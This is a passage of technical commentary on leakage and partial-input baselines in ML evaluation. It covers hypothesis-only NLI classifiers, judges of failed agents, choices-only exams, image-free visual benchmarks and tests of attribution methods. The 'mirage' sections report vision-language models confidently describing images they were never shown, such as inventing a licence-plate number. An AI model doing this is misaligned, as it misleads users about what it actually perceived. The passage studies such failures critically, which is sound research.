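That example is less convincing than it looks. Elazar and colleagues inserted the correct answer at a random place in an unrelated passage so that the question-only model could pick it out. The answer may have stood out from the surrounding text, which would be leakage. The same model scored only 89.6% with the real passages.

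Their most informative result came from retraining models after adding randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to MultiNLI's training data. The attentiveness of one model, T5-large, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 89.3%. Ordinary test accuracy therefore doesn't show how differently the two versions of the model respond to the premise.

The retraining result suggests another reason for the low attentiveness on MultiNLI. Workers wrote each MultiNLI hypothesis for a specific premise, so the dataset contains almost no pairs of unrelated sentences, and a model trained on it may not have learned to label such pairs neutral. SQuAD2.0, by contrast, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer.

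As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would score very well on attentiveness, because random pairs share few. A tendency to answer "neutral" would also raise the score. This complicates their finding that including nine worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI from 53.7 to 77.4% but lowered its attentiveness from 92.9 to 62.0%. The examples may have taught GPT-3 to use clues, or just to answer "neutral" less often.

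Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because neutral was the right label for only 70% of a sample of 50 random pairs. SNLI's captions mostly describe people, and readers assume that "a man" in both sentences is the same man, so unrelated descriptions often contradict each other. The positive result for SNLI and the mixed results for MultiNLI therefore come from different tests as well as different data.

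### A label split across both sentences

Even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance, a dataset can contain shortcuts that let a model succeed without understanding how the sentences relate. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an example by adding one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the pair of code words determines the label.

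| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so knowing only one code word doesn't help predict the label. This is a three-way version of the XOR example. In a dataset of only these nine combinations, a classifier that sees one half of each pair can't beat chance, but one that sees both halves can get every label right by memorizing the table.

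Real data contain milder versions of the same thing. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so with one extra word the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the whole premise. For example, given the hypothesis that a young boy is crying and the premise word "camera", the model answered "contradiction". In the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling. A person might make the same guess, but it would still be a guess, made without knowing what the premise says about the boy.

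### Judges of failed AI agents

Researchers now use the same kind of baseline to check tests of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. When an agent fails, a developer may give the log to another language model, called a judge, and ask which step caused the failure. Benchmarks compare the judge's answer with the step labelled as the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced one such benchmark and reported that all of its judging methods beat random guessing.

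Random guessing is a weak baseline if the labels follow a pattern. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that use only the length of the log, such as always naming the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service tasks, the last-step rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time and beat a GPT-4o judge on all three.

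The cause is a labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs to find the step after which success was no longer possible, but only 66 of 596 failures had one. In the others the agent gave up, and the label marks the point where it did so, which is nearly always at the end. On failures with a verified step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a judge exceeds the best such rule. When they told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, about the convention, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, so most of its apparent mistakes had come from using a different definition of the decisive step.

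In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple word-based classifier that read only one step of a run at a time. On one benchmark, it found the first error in 82 of 163 failed runs. GPT-4.1, which read every step up to the current one, also found it in 82, but only 36 runs were common to both. The classifier did better on errors that the benchmark's creators had inserted and GPT-4.1 on errors that agents had made on their own, so their equal accuracy depended on the benchmark's mix of the two kinds of error.

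On another set, 311 logs from an agent playing text games, a classifier that scored each step in isolation found the inserted error every time. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it 58.8% of the time. The faulty step may state its mistake plainly, or its wording may contain traces of how the error was inserted. Xu and Gao reworded that step, and GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed. But the classifier still found the error in 273 of 285 reworded logs, so the rewording had left most of the clue in place.

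These logs have a second clue, which was easier to remove. The agent's recorded reasoning stops right after the inserted error, so naming the last step with any reasoning is correct in 310 of the 311. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small language models on the labels, and these judges scored 99.7 to 100%. When Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, leaving the error where it was, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, about as much as a classifier that can't detect where the reasoning stops. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, so only they had depended heavily on the clue, although all of the judges had access to it.

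## Answering exam questions without the question or the image

Researchers have to train a hypothesis-only classifier on thousands of examples before it can guess labels, but they can skip this step with a large language model. They can delete part of an exam question and ask the model to answer what remains, so the predictor is the target model itself, given only part of the input. Some researchers delete the question text and leave only the answer choices, while others delete the image that the question is about. Models often do much better than chance either way.

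### Only the answer choices

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open language models on three multiple-choice tests, showing them the choices without the questions, after 5 to 25 worked examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the models beat the majority baseline, by up to 33 percentage points. LLaMA-2 70B scored highest, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the correct answer.

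Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers showed models the question with the correct answer in all four positions, so only a model that had memorized the test could identify the right letter. With this prompt and two similar ones, the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

The models also did more than recognize choices that sound true. On ARC, a test of grade-school science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, they did worse when they judged each choice separately than when they saw all four together. A full set of choices can reveal the question. Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question to fit the choices and then answer it. This method was about as accurate on ARC and MMLU as choosing directly, but the two methods got partly different items right. The average kappa between their records of right and wrong answers was only 0.32.

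Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models. They took 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, and ran every model with the full question and with only the choices, with and without written reasoning. In the choices-only runs, they told the model that the question was missing and instructed it to use "any strategy necessary". All the models scored well above chance in these runs. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where random guessing gets 25%.

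Reasoning helped less without the question than with it. With full questions, it improved accuracy in 27 of the 36 combinations of model and test according to the paper's introduction, or 25 according to its results section, which counts only significant gains. With the choices alone, it improved accuracy in 15. For example, GPT-5 mini's choices-only accuracy rose from 46.4% to 52.9% on ARC, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 46.5% to 45.3% on MMLU. Making GPT-5 mini reason for longer added little. Models therefore seem to get most of their choices-only accuracy without written reasoning.

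On SuperGPQA, three of the models scored about the same with and without the question when they answered immediately. Seeing the question helped them noticeably more when they reasoned first.

### Guessing the missing question

To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning about ARC questions, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and categorized the strategies. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them, with 93% agreement. They used logistic regression to test which strategies were associated with correct answers. A negative coefficient in this table means that reasoning with that strategy led to the correct answer less often.

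| What the reasoning does | Example | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out false choices | Rabbits don't eat mice | 0.26 | 0.197 |
| Recalls facts about the choices | Living things need energy | 0.03 | 0.888 |
| Guesses the original question | It probably asks how to get reliable results | −0.02 | 0.906 |
| Notes patterns among the choices | Three of the four are non-renewable | −0.35 | 0.090 |
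| Uses a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number | −0.70 | 0.002 |
| Doesn't support the answer given | Calls a prediction impossible, then picks D | −1.46 | 0.067 |

Shallow cues were significantly associated with failure, and no other strategy had a significant association. The paper's text also describes unsupported answers as significant, but their p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold. On MMLU, no strategy significantly predicted success or failure.

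When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the original in 83% of the successful cases and 9% of the failures on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU. In one example, the choices were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model wrote that only trees are renewable, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource, and picked trees.

If a model can reconstruct the question from the choices, deleting the question doesn't remove all of its information. Choices-only success is then weaker evidence for the usual interpretation, that the model has found a shortcut and would ignore the question even if it had one. As in the earlier example where one input is a copy of the other, a model could rely entirely on the question when it is there and still do well without it. To answer the reconstructed question, it would also need the knowledge the exam is meant to test, such as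 which resources are renewable.

However, the gap between 83% and 9% doesn't show that guessing the question produced the correct answers. A model might pick trees because they are the odd one out and then write a question to fit that answer. If the answer happens to be correct, the question will often match the original. Reasoning that included a guess at the question was also no more likely to end in a correct answer than reasoning without one.

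Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models' reasoning was informative. When models reasoned, they mostly kept the answers they gave without reasoning, and over 90% of the time GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which answer a model had picked. A justification written after the choice would pass both checks. Balepur and colleagues also altered the choices in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched answers. The paper treats the reasoning as "soft evidence" about strategy, which seems right.

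Editing the choices gives more direct evidence. One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini picked the glass bottle. This is a shortcut, but one case can't establish how common such shortcuts are or whether Gemini uses them when it has the question. When reasoning about full questions, the model usually used shallow cues to check an answer it had already worked out.

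### Visual exams without the images

Deleting the image is a more serious test in one respect, because benchmark designers include images so that models have to look at them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, 200 questions about images they hadn't attached. On average, every model they tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, a behaviour the researchers call a mirage. For example, when asked for the number on a car's licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number.

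They then ran four leading models on six visual benchmarks with and without the images, leaving the prompts unchanged. Their mirage score is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%.

These percentages include correct answers that a model would get by chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that is right 75% of the time with the images would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them. In a more extreme case from *ModaLens* (2026), a medical model was right on 93.1% of yes-or-no questions when it had a chest X-ray and the written report, and on 84.6% with only the question, so it kept 91% of its accuracy. But "yes" was the right answer to 84.6% of the questions.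 Without the X-ray and report, the model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the "yes" questions and the "no" questions, was 50%, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to correct for chance on three of the benchmarks, by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both scores before dividing them. The correction uses 20% for MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), which have five choices, and 25% for their four-choice version of MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The results for GPT-5.1 are as follows.

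| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 keeps about half of its advantage over random guessing without the images. This is less than the headline figure, but still a serious problem for tests of visual understanding.

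Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, leaving out the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The comparison with radiologists is better evidence about the benchmark than about radiology. In *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the questions, with both right and wrong answers, from the text of radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays. The earlier results on machine-written hypotheses suggest that answers written this way contain plenty of clues to which one is right. The paper's human scores come from three radiology residents who read 200 cases, the best of whom got 77.3% right. Unlike the model, the residents hadn't first studied 100,000 of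 the benchmark's answers.

The text-only model's result shows that ReXVQA contains enough textual clues for a high score. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, the result doesn't show whether the full models use those clues.

### The same view with different instructions

Asadi and colleagues also added an instruction to GPT-5.1's prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tested. GPT-5.1 did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, better with the instruction in 5, and equally well in 2.

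The question and choices were the same in both conditions, so a loss of information can't explain the drop. A prompted model is only one predictor, so its score is a lower bound on the score achievable from that view. Benchmark designers often look for questions to remove by telling a model to guess the answers without the image, and the result implies that this method misses some questions that don't need it.

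Asadi and colleagues suggest that the unchanged prompt puts the model into a different mode, in which it acts as though it had an image and uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. A simpler possibility is that the instruction makes the model more cautious. When Balepur and colleagues replaced their choices-only prompt with a standard one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on ARC with reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, and they attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer. Asadi and colleagues compared the two modes in one model with one wording of the instruction, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

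Other details of the prompt also affect image-free scores. Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, and all the prompts used to get the mirage scores named it. Recent studies handle the missing image differently. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tells models that no image is available, while *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image and leaves the prompt unchanged, so their image-free scores aren't directly comparable. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) combines the two experiments in this section by giving models the choices alone, the choices with the question, the choices with the image, and all three.

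How the image is removed also changes the result. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of the correct answers it had given with the X-ray. When the researchers showed it random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, it always answered "no", so it kept only the correct answers that had been "no". Those made up 25 to 41% of the correct answers for Qwen and two other models that reacted the same way.

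### A ratio of accuracies is not agreement

A mirage score of 75% doesn't establish that, of the questions a model answers correctly with images, it also answers three quarters correctly without them. For the same reason, COMPAS and a formula of equal accuracy can disagree about many defendants. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with images and 60 without, which gives a score of 75%. It could get anywhere from 40 to 60 questions right both times. The minimum is 40 because 80 and 60 add up to 140 and there are only 100 questions.

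| | Greatest overlap | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 60 | 40 |
| Right only with the image | 20 | 40 |
| Right only without the image | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong both times | 20 | 0 |
| Mirage score | 75% | 75% |
| Same answer both times | 60–80% | 40% |

With the smallest overlap, removing the image changes the model's answers to 60 of the 100 questions, and the model loses half of its correct answers. With the greatest overlap, it loses only a quarter. The last row has a range because a model can give two different wrong answers to the same question.

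The published figures for GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA partly determine how many of its correct answers stayed correct without the images. It answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly with images and 456 without. Asadi and colleagues then used a procedure called B-Clean to delete every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. That left 240 questions, of which GPT-5.1 got about 37 right with images. If these figures come from the same run, its other 604 correct answers with images were among the 802 deleted questions. It had failed 346 of those 802 without images, so it got at least 604 − 346 = 258 questions right both times. Between 40% and 71% of its correct answers with images therefore stayed correct without them, and the mirage score is the upper bound, 71%.

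B-Clean, which Asadi and colleagues present as a way to keep only questions that need the image, also deletes questions that a model got right without the image by luck. If three models guessed independently on a five-choice test, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark that was impossible without images. It deleted 77% of MicroVQA. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing, so B-Clean may also have selected questions with misleading wording or wrong answers in the key.

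Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap directly in *JMed48k*. They ran 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese healthcare licensing exams, with and without the images, and sorted each model's results into the four groups in the first column of the table above. Many of the specialized medical models' correct answers stayed correct without the images. The effect of removing the images also varied greatly by profession, which a single overall score would not show. Proprietary models' scores fell by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 on the public health nurses' exam.

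Even a measured overlap doesn't show what a model relies on when it has the image. To test this, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, chosen so that the correct answer either stayed the same or reversed. Qwen3-VL-32B, which kept 64.3% of its correct answers with no image, changed 48.4% of them when the correct answer reversed and 25.7% when it stayed the same. Its answers therefore depend partly on the content of the X-ray, although it should have changed all of them in the first case and none in the second.

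Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the right answer reversed and 13.6% when it didn't, so whether it changed an answer had almost nothing to do with the finding in question. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Both models scored lower on the full set of 2,548 questions than a medical language model that never received the X-rays.

### Inside models that have the image

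In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages in the activations of models that did have the image. They propose that two mechanisms can lead to the same answer. In one, which they call textual bias, the model ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question. In the other, which they call a spurious image, the model internally represents visual content that isn't there and answers from that. Removing textual clues from a benchmark might prevent textual bias but not spurious images.

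They tested two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, on three benchmarks. For each question, they compared the model's response with the image to its response without, and labelled the response with the image as follows:

- Mirage-like, if both responses gave the same answer and the similarity of their wording was above 0.7, on a measure that compares which words appear and ignores their order.
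- Not mirage-like, if the response without the image expressed uncertainty because the image was missing, or called the question impossible without it.
- Ambiguous, and left out, if the model gave a mirage without the image but its response with the image differed in answer or wording.

They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and looked for questions where some wordings led to mirage-like responses and others didn't. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. On VQA-RAD, linear probes trained on activations from these pairs predicted the label with 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the responses reached 62% and 59%.

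The labels don't reliably show whether the model used the image. A model that examines an X-ray and correctly finds it normal may give the same answer, in much the same standard phrases, as it would have guessed without the X-ray, and the rule would call this a mirage. The "not mirage-like" label depends only on what the model does when the image is missing, but a model that says it has no image in that run may still ignore the image when given one. The probes may therefore be detecting how likely the model is to answer a given wording of the question without an image.

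Leakage also affects the most accurate probes, which Ben-Levi and colleagues trained on the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. These probes reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. But the model's response without the image determines the label, and the activations from that run can reveal whether the response will say that the image is missing. The probes can therefore succeed without any information about how the model uses an image when it has one.

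Ben-Levi and colleagues tried two other labelling rules and kept this one because the others made the probes much less accurate. That is a weak reason, because a label can be easier to predict without being more accurate. Some samples are also very small, with only 18 paired examples for Ovis on MedXpertQA. On those examples, one linear probe did worse than the classifier that read only the responses (63.3% against 66.7%), although Ben-Levi and colleagues write that this never happened.

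The evidence for two mechanisms is indirect. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where nearly all the questions with mirage-like responses seem to need the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question's text raises the log-probability that Ovis assigns to the correct answer, compared with an empty prompt. This measure is close to the pointwise V-information described earlier, but it uses one prompted model instead of two trained ones. The average was positive for the other two benchmarks but −0.41 for VQA-RAD, which means the text made the correct answer less likely on average. They infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images.

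A fixed habit of answering "yes" or "no" would explain the same result without any imagined image. LLaVA-Med-7B has such a habit, which is why it gives the same answer with and without an X-ray. One of Ben-Levi and colleagues' own tests also counts against the proposal. If mixing the two mechanisms makes mirages harder to detect on the other benchmarks, probes should do better when trained only on questions that need an image, or only on questions that don't. These probes did no better, with accuracies of 58 to 61%. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that people and models differ on which questions need an image, but the result is equally compatible with there being no such split between questions.

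They acknowledge that their claim is correlational and that the two mechanisms are a hypothesis. Testing that hypothesis would require altering the activations that the probes pick out and checking whether the model's answers then depend more on the image. An easier way to test the labels would be to swap the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did. If mirage-like answers change to match the new image, the labels are wrong.

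Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that a model that ignores images can do almost as well in training as one that uses them, if the images add little information beyond the question. They trained ten models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The models answered 45–88% of such questions before this training and 3–18% after it, but they also began to decline some questions with valid images.

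On a benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues hadn't used for training, the rate of mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original. Under the labelling rule in *Mirage Probes*, many responses would switch from mirage-like to not mirage-like after this training, even if the model's answers with the image stayed exactly the same.

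## Deleting words and pixels from the input

Removing a whole image shows how well a model does without it, but not which parts of the image the model used. To find out, researchers delete individual words or pixels and see how the output changes. Most of this work tests attribution methods, which score each word or pixel by its contribution to the output. If the scores are right, deleting the highest-scoring parts should change the output, and keeping only those parts should preserve it.

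### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two checks into scores for text classifiers. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original prediction when it reads the text x, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive, and the explanation picks out three words. The model's confidence is 35% without those words and 90% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

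Many attribution methods rank all the words instead of choosing a few, so DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% in turn and averaged the scores. They tested several rankings on film reviews, using a classifier built on BERT. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking. Another ranking used attention weights, internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each word. It matched the words that people had highlighted better than LIME did, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.129, which suggests that an explanation can look more right to people and still be a worse guide to the model.

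Redundancy in the input also makes comprehensiveness scores misleading. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either is enough to make the model answer "positive", an explanation that picks out only one scores near zero.

### Strange inputs

Both scores can also change just because the damaged input is unlike the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect using ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, an image classifier that labels 76.7% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, but the original classifier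 couldn't use it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that the cause of such a drop is clear for a single trained model, since replacing part of the input changed the output. But they object that the size of the change depends on accidents of training. They imagine a BERT model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with BERT's blank token always produces the same input, which the model never saw while learning the task, so its answer depends largely on factors such as its random starting weights.

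Suppose the model gives a blank input a 70% chance of being positive, and is 95% sure that "good" is positive and "bad" is negative. Deleting "good" then lowers its confidence in its original answer by 25 points, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 65. "Bad" would seem far more important, but only because of the model's prediction for the blank, which it didn't learn from the data.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of deleting words: cutting them out, replacing them with the blank token, setting their vectors to zero, blocking the model's attention to them, and filling the gaps with words from a language model. Classifiers stayed most accurate with the blank token or blocked attention. Filling the gaps regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is strange, but filled-in text may look normal and lower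 accuracy because the new words changed the meaning.

Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training example with 50 to 95% of its words deleted at random and the label unchanged. This made classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text and lowered their accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average. It also changed the explanation scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the highest comprehensiveness score that a random search over sets of words found fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points.

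Hase and colleagues take such changes as evidence that strange inputs heavily influence the scores. That is probably right, but training on text with random gaps also rewards a model for drawing on many words at once, which would make any small group of words less important. This training also produces a different model, so it can't explain a model already in use.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own solution, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new model for each attribution method and each amount of damage:

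1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by their importance to the original model.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, and average over five training runs.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels and retraining, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives the results on ImageNet. The random ranking and the edge detector are controls that ignore the model. The next three methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The last two repeat the gradient calculation on 15 noisy copies of the image and combine the results.

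| Ranking | Accuracy with top 90% removed | Accuracy with only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

In the first test, the three basic methods did worse than random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) calls the poor results a "striking conflict" with the theory behind attribution methods. The second test nearly reversed the order of the methods, with the three basic ones beating both random ranking and VarGrad. They also did so on Hooker and colleagues' other two datasets, which contain photographs of birds and of food.

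Retraining also has the drawback described earlier, because the new model's accuracy reflects what can still be learned from the damaged data, not what the original model used. Suppose the original model reads only input A, and input B is an exact copy of A. A correct explanation identifies A, but a new model trained without A can use B and lose no accuracy, so the explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs, and try several levels of damage, hoping to see a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed.

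Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an artificial dataset that has 16 input features, only four of which carry a signal about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts those four last. Without retraining, deleting the other 12 quickly lowered the model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the four useful features. They conclude that testing without retraining can make a completely wrong ranking look good.

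However, their formula for the data adds a shared random disturbance to all 16 inputs. A least-squares model, the type they used, predicts best by giving weight to the 12 other inputs to subtract that disturbance. The original model therefore does rely on them, as the test without retraining indicates. The result of the test with retraining is correct as a description of the data.

### Damaged context for language models

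O'Connor and Andreas set out to measure what language models can extract from earlier text, so retraining suits their question. Written as a formula, with loss as the average uncertainty about the next token, their measure of the damage is

ablated information = (loss with damaged text − loss with full text) / (loss without the text − loss with full text)

For example, if 512 extra tokens lower the loss from 5.00 to 4.90 bits, and a damaged version of them lowers it only to 4.92, the damage has removed 20% of the usable information. O'Connor and Andreas calculated this percentage separately for the first 256 tokens after the damaged stretch and for the next 256.

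| Damage to the 512 earlier tokens | Lost for the first 256 tokens | Lost for the next 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with still earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

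Word order matters even hundreds of words back, though the order of whole sentences matters little. The topic alone isn't enough, since replacing the text with an earlier passage on the same subject removed more than half of the information. According to the paper's abstract, shuffling words within sentences and keeping only nouns each remove less than 15% at both distances. But in the results section, shuffling removes 55% at the longer distance, and keeping only nouns removes 20% at the shorter one.

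These are all shares of a small improvement. The longer context lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by roughly 4%, or about 0.06 bits per token.

At the longer distance, models given only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted better than models given the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shortened text reduced overfitting.

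### When the mask gives away the answer

O'Connor and Andreas applied the same rule to every text, but an attribution method selects different pixels for each image. The positions of those pixels can reveal the class even without their values.

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of images of the digits 0 and 1, all with black corners. An explainer classifies each image, then keeps only the top-left pixel for a 0 and only the bottom-right pixel for a 1, and paints everything else grey. The pixel it keeps is always black, so its colour doesn't help identify the digit. But a predictor trained on these masked images can learn which position goes with which digit, and it will then recover every label.

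Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information in this kind of test into parts. With C for the class, M for the mask (the record of which pixels are missing) and x′ for the damaged image, the Shannon information that x′ carries about C is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known. The second is what the mask reveals on its own. The third is what the mask adds once the damaged image is known. In the example, the pixel values add 0 bits and the mask on its own reveals 1 bit. The third term is 0 because anyone can read the mask off the grey areas, so the total of 1 bit comes entirely from the mask.

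Rong and colleagues found substantial leakage of this kind in common attribution methods. They trained a classifier on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy came close to 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier using the full images.

This may explain the reversed rankings in Hooker and colleagues' results. If the mask traces the outline of an object, a retrained model can recognize the object whether the pixels inside the outline are removed or are the only ones kept. Accuracy then stays high in both tests, which counts against the method when those pixels are removed and in its favour when they are kept. Random masks contain no information about the class.

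To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. On CIFAR-10, this moved smoothed Integrated Gradients from last to first among four methods in the removal test. Across eight methods, the correlation between the ranking from deleting the most important pixels first and the ranking from deleting the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61. The filled-in images were closer to the original model's training data, so testing that model without retraining gave nearly the same rankings as retraining, in under 1% of the time.

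A drawback of filling in pixels from their neighbours is that it can restore scattered pixels better than a large missing region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that simple processing unrelated to the model often improves an attribution method's scores, both with retraining and with Rong and colleagues' version, because the tests favour blurry maps. It also proves that attributions with less information about the model can score better. The bias towards blurry maps may partly explain VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tends to remove whole objects.

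### Training the evaluator on random masks

The corner-pixel code can arise unintentionally. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train an explainer, which selects pixels, together with a predictor, which predicts the label from them. They proved that the best solution keeps at most one pixel per image if the image determines the label, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and each extra pixel incurs a penalty. The explainer classifies the image and encodes the result in the pixel's position, from which the predictor recovers it.

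One such method, L2X, came close to this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel.

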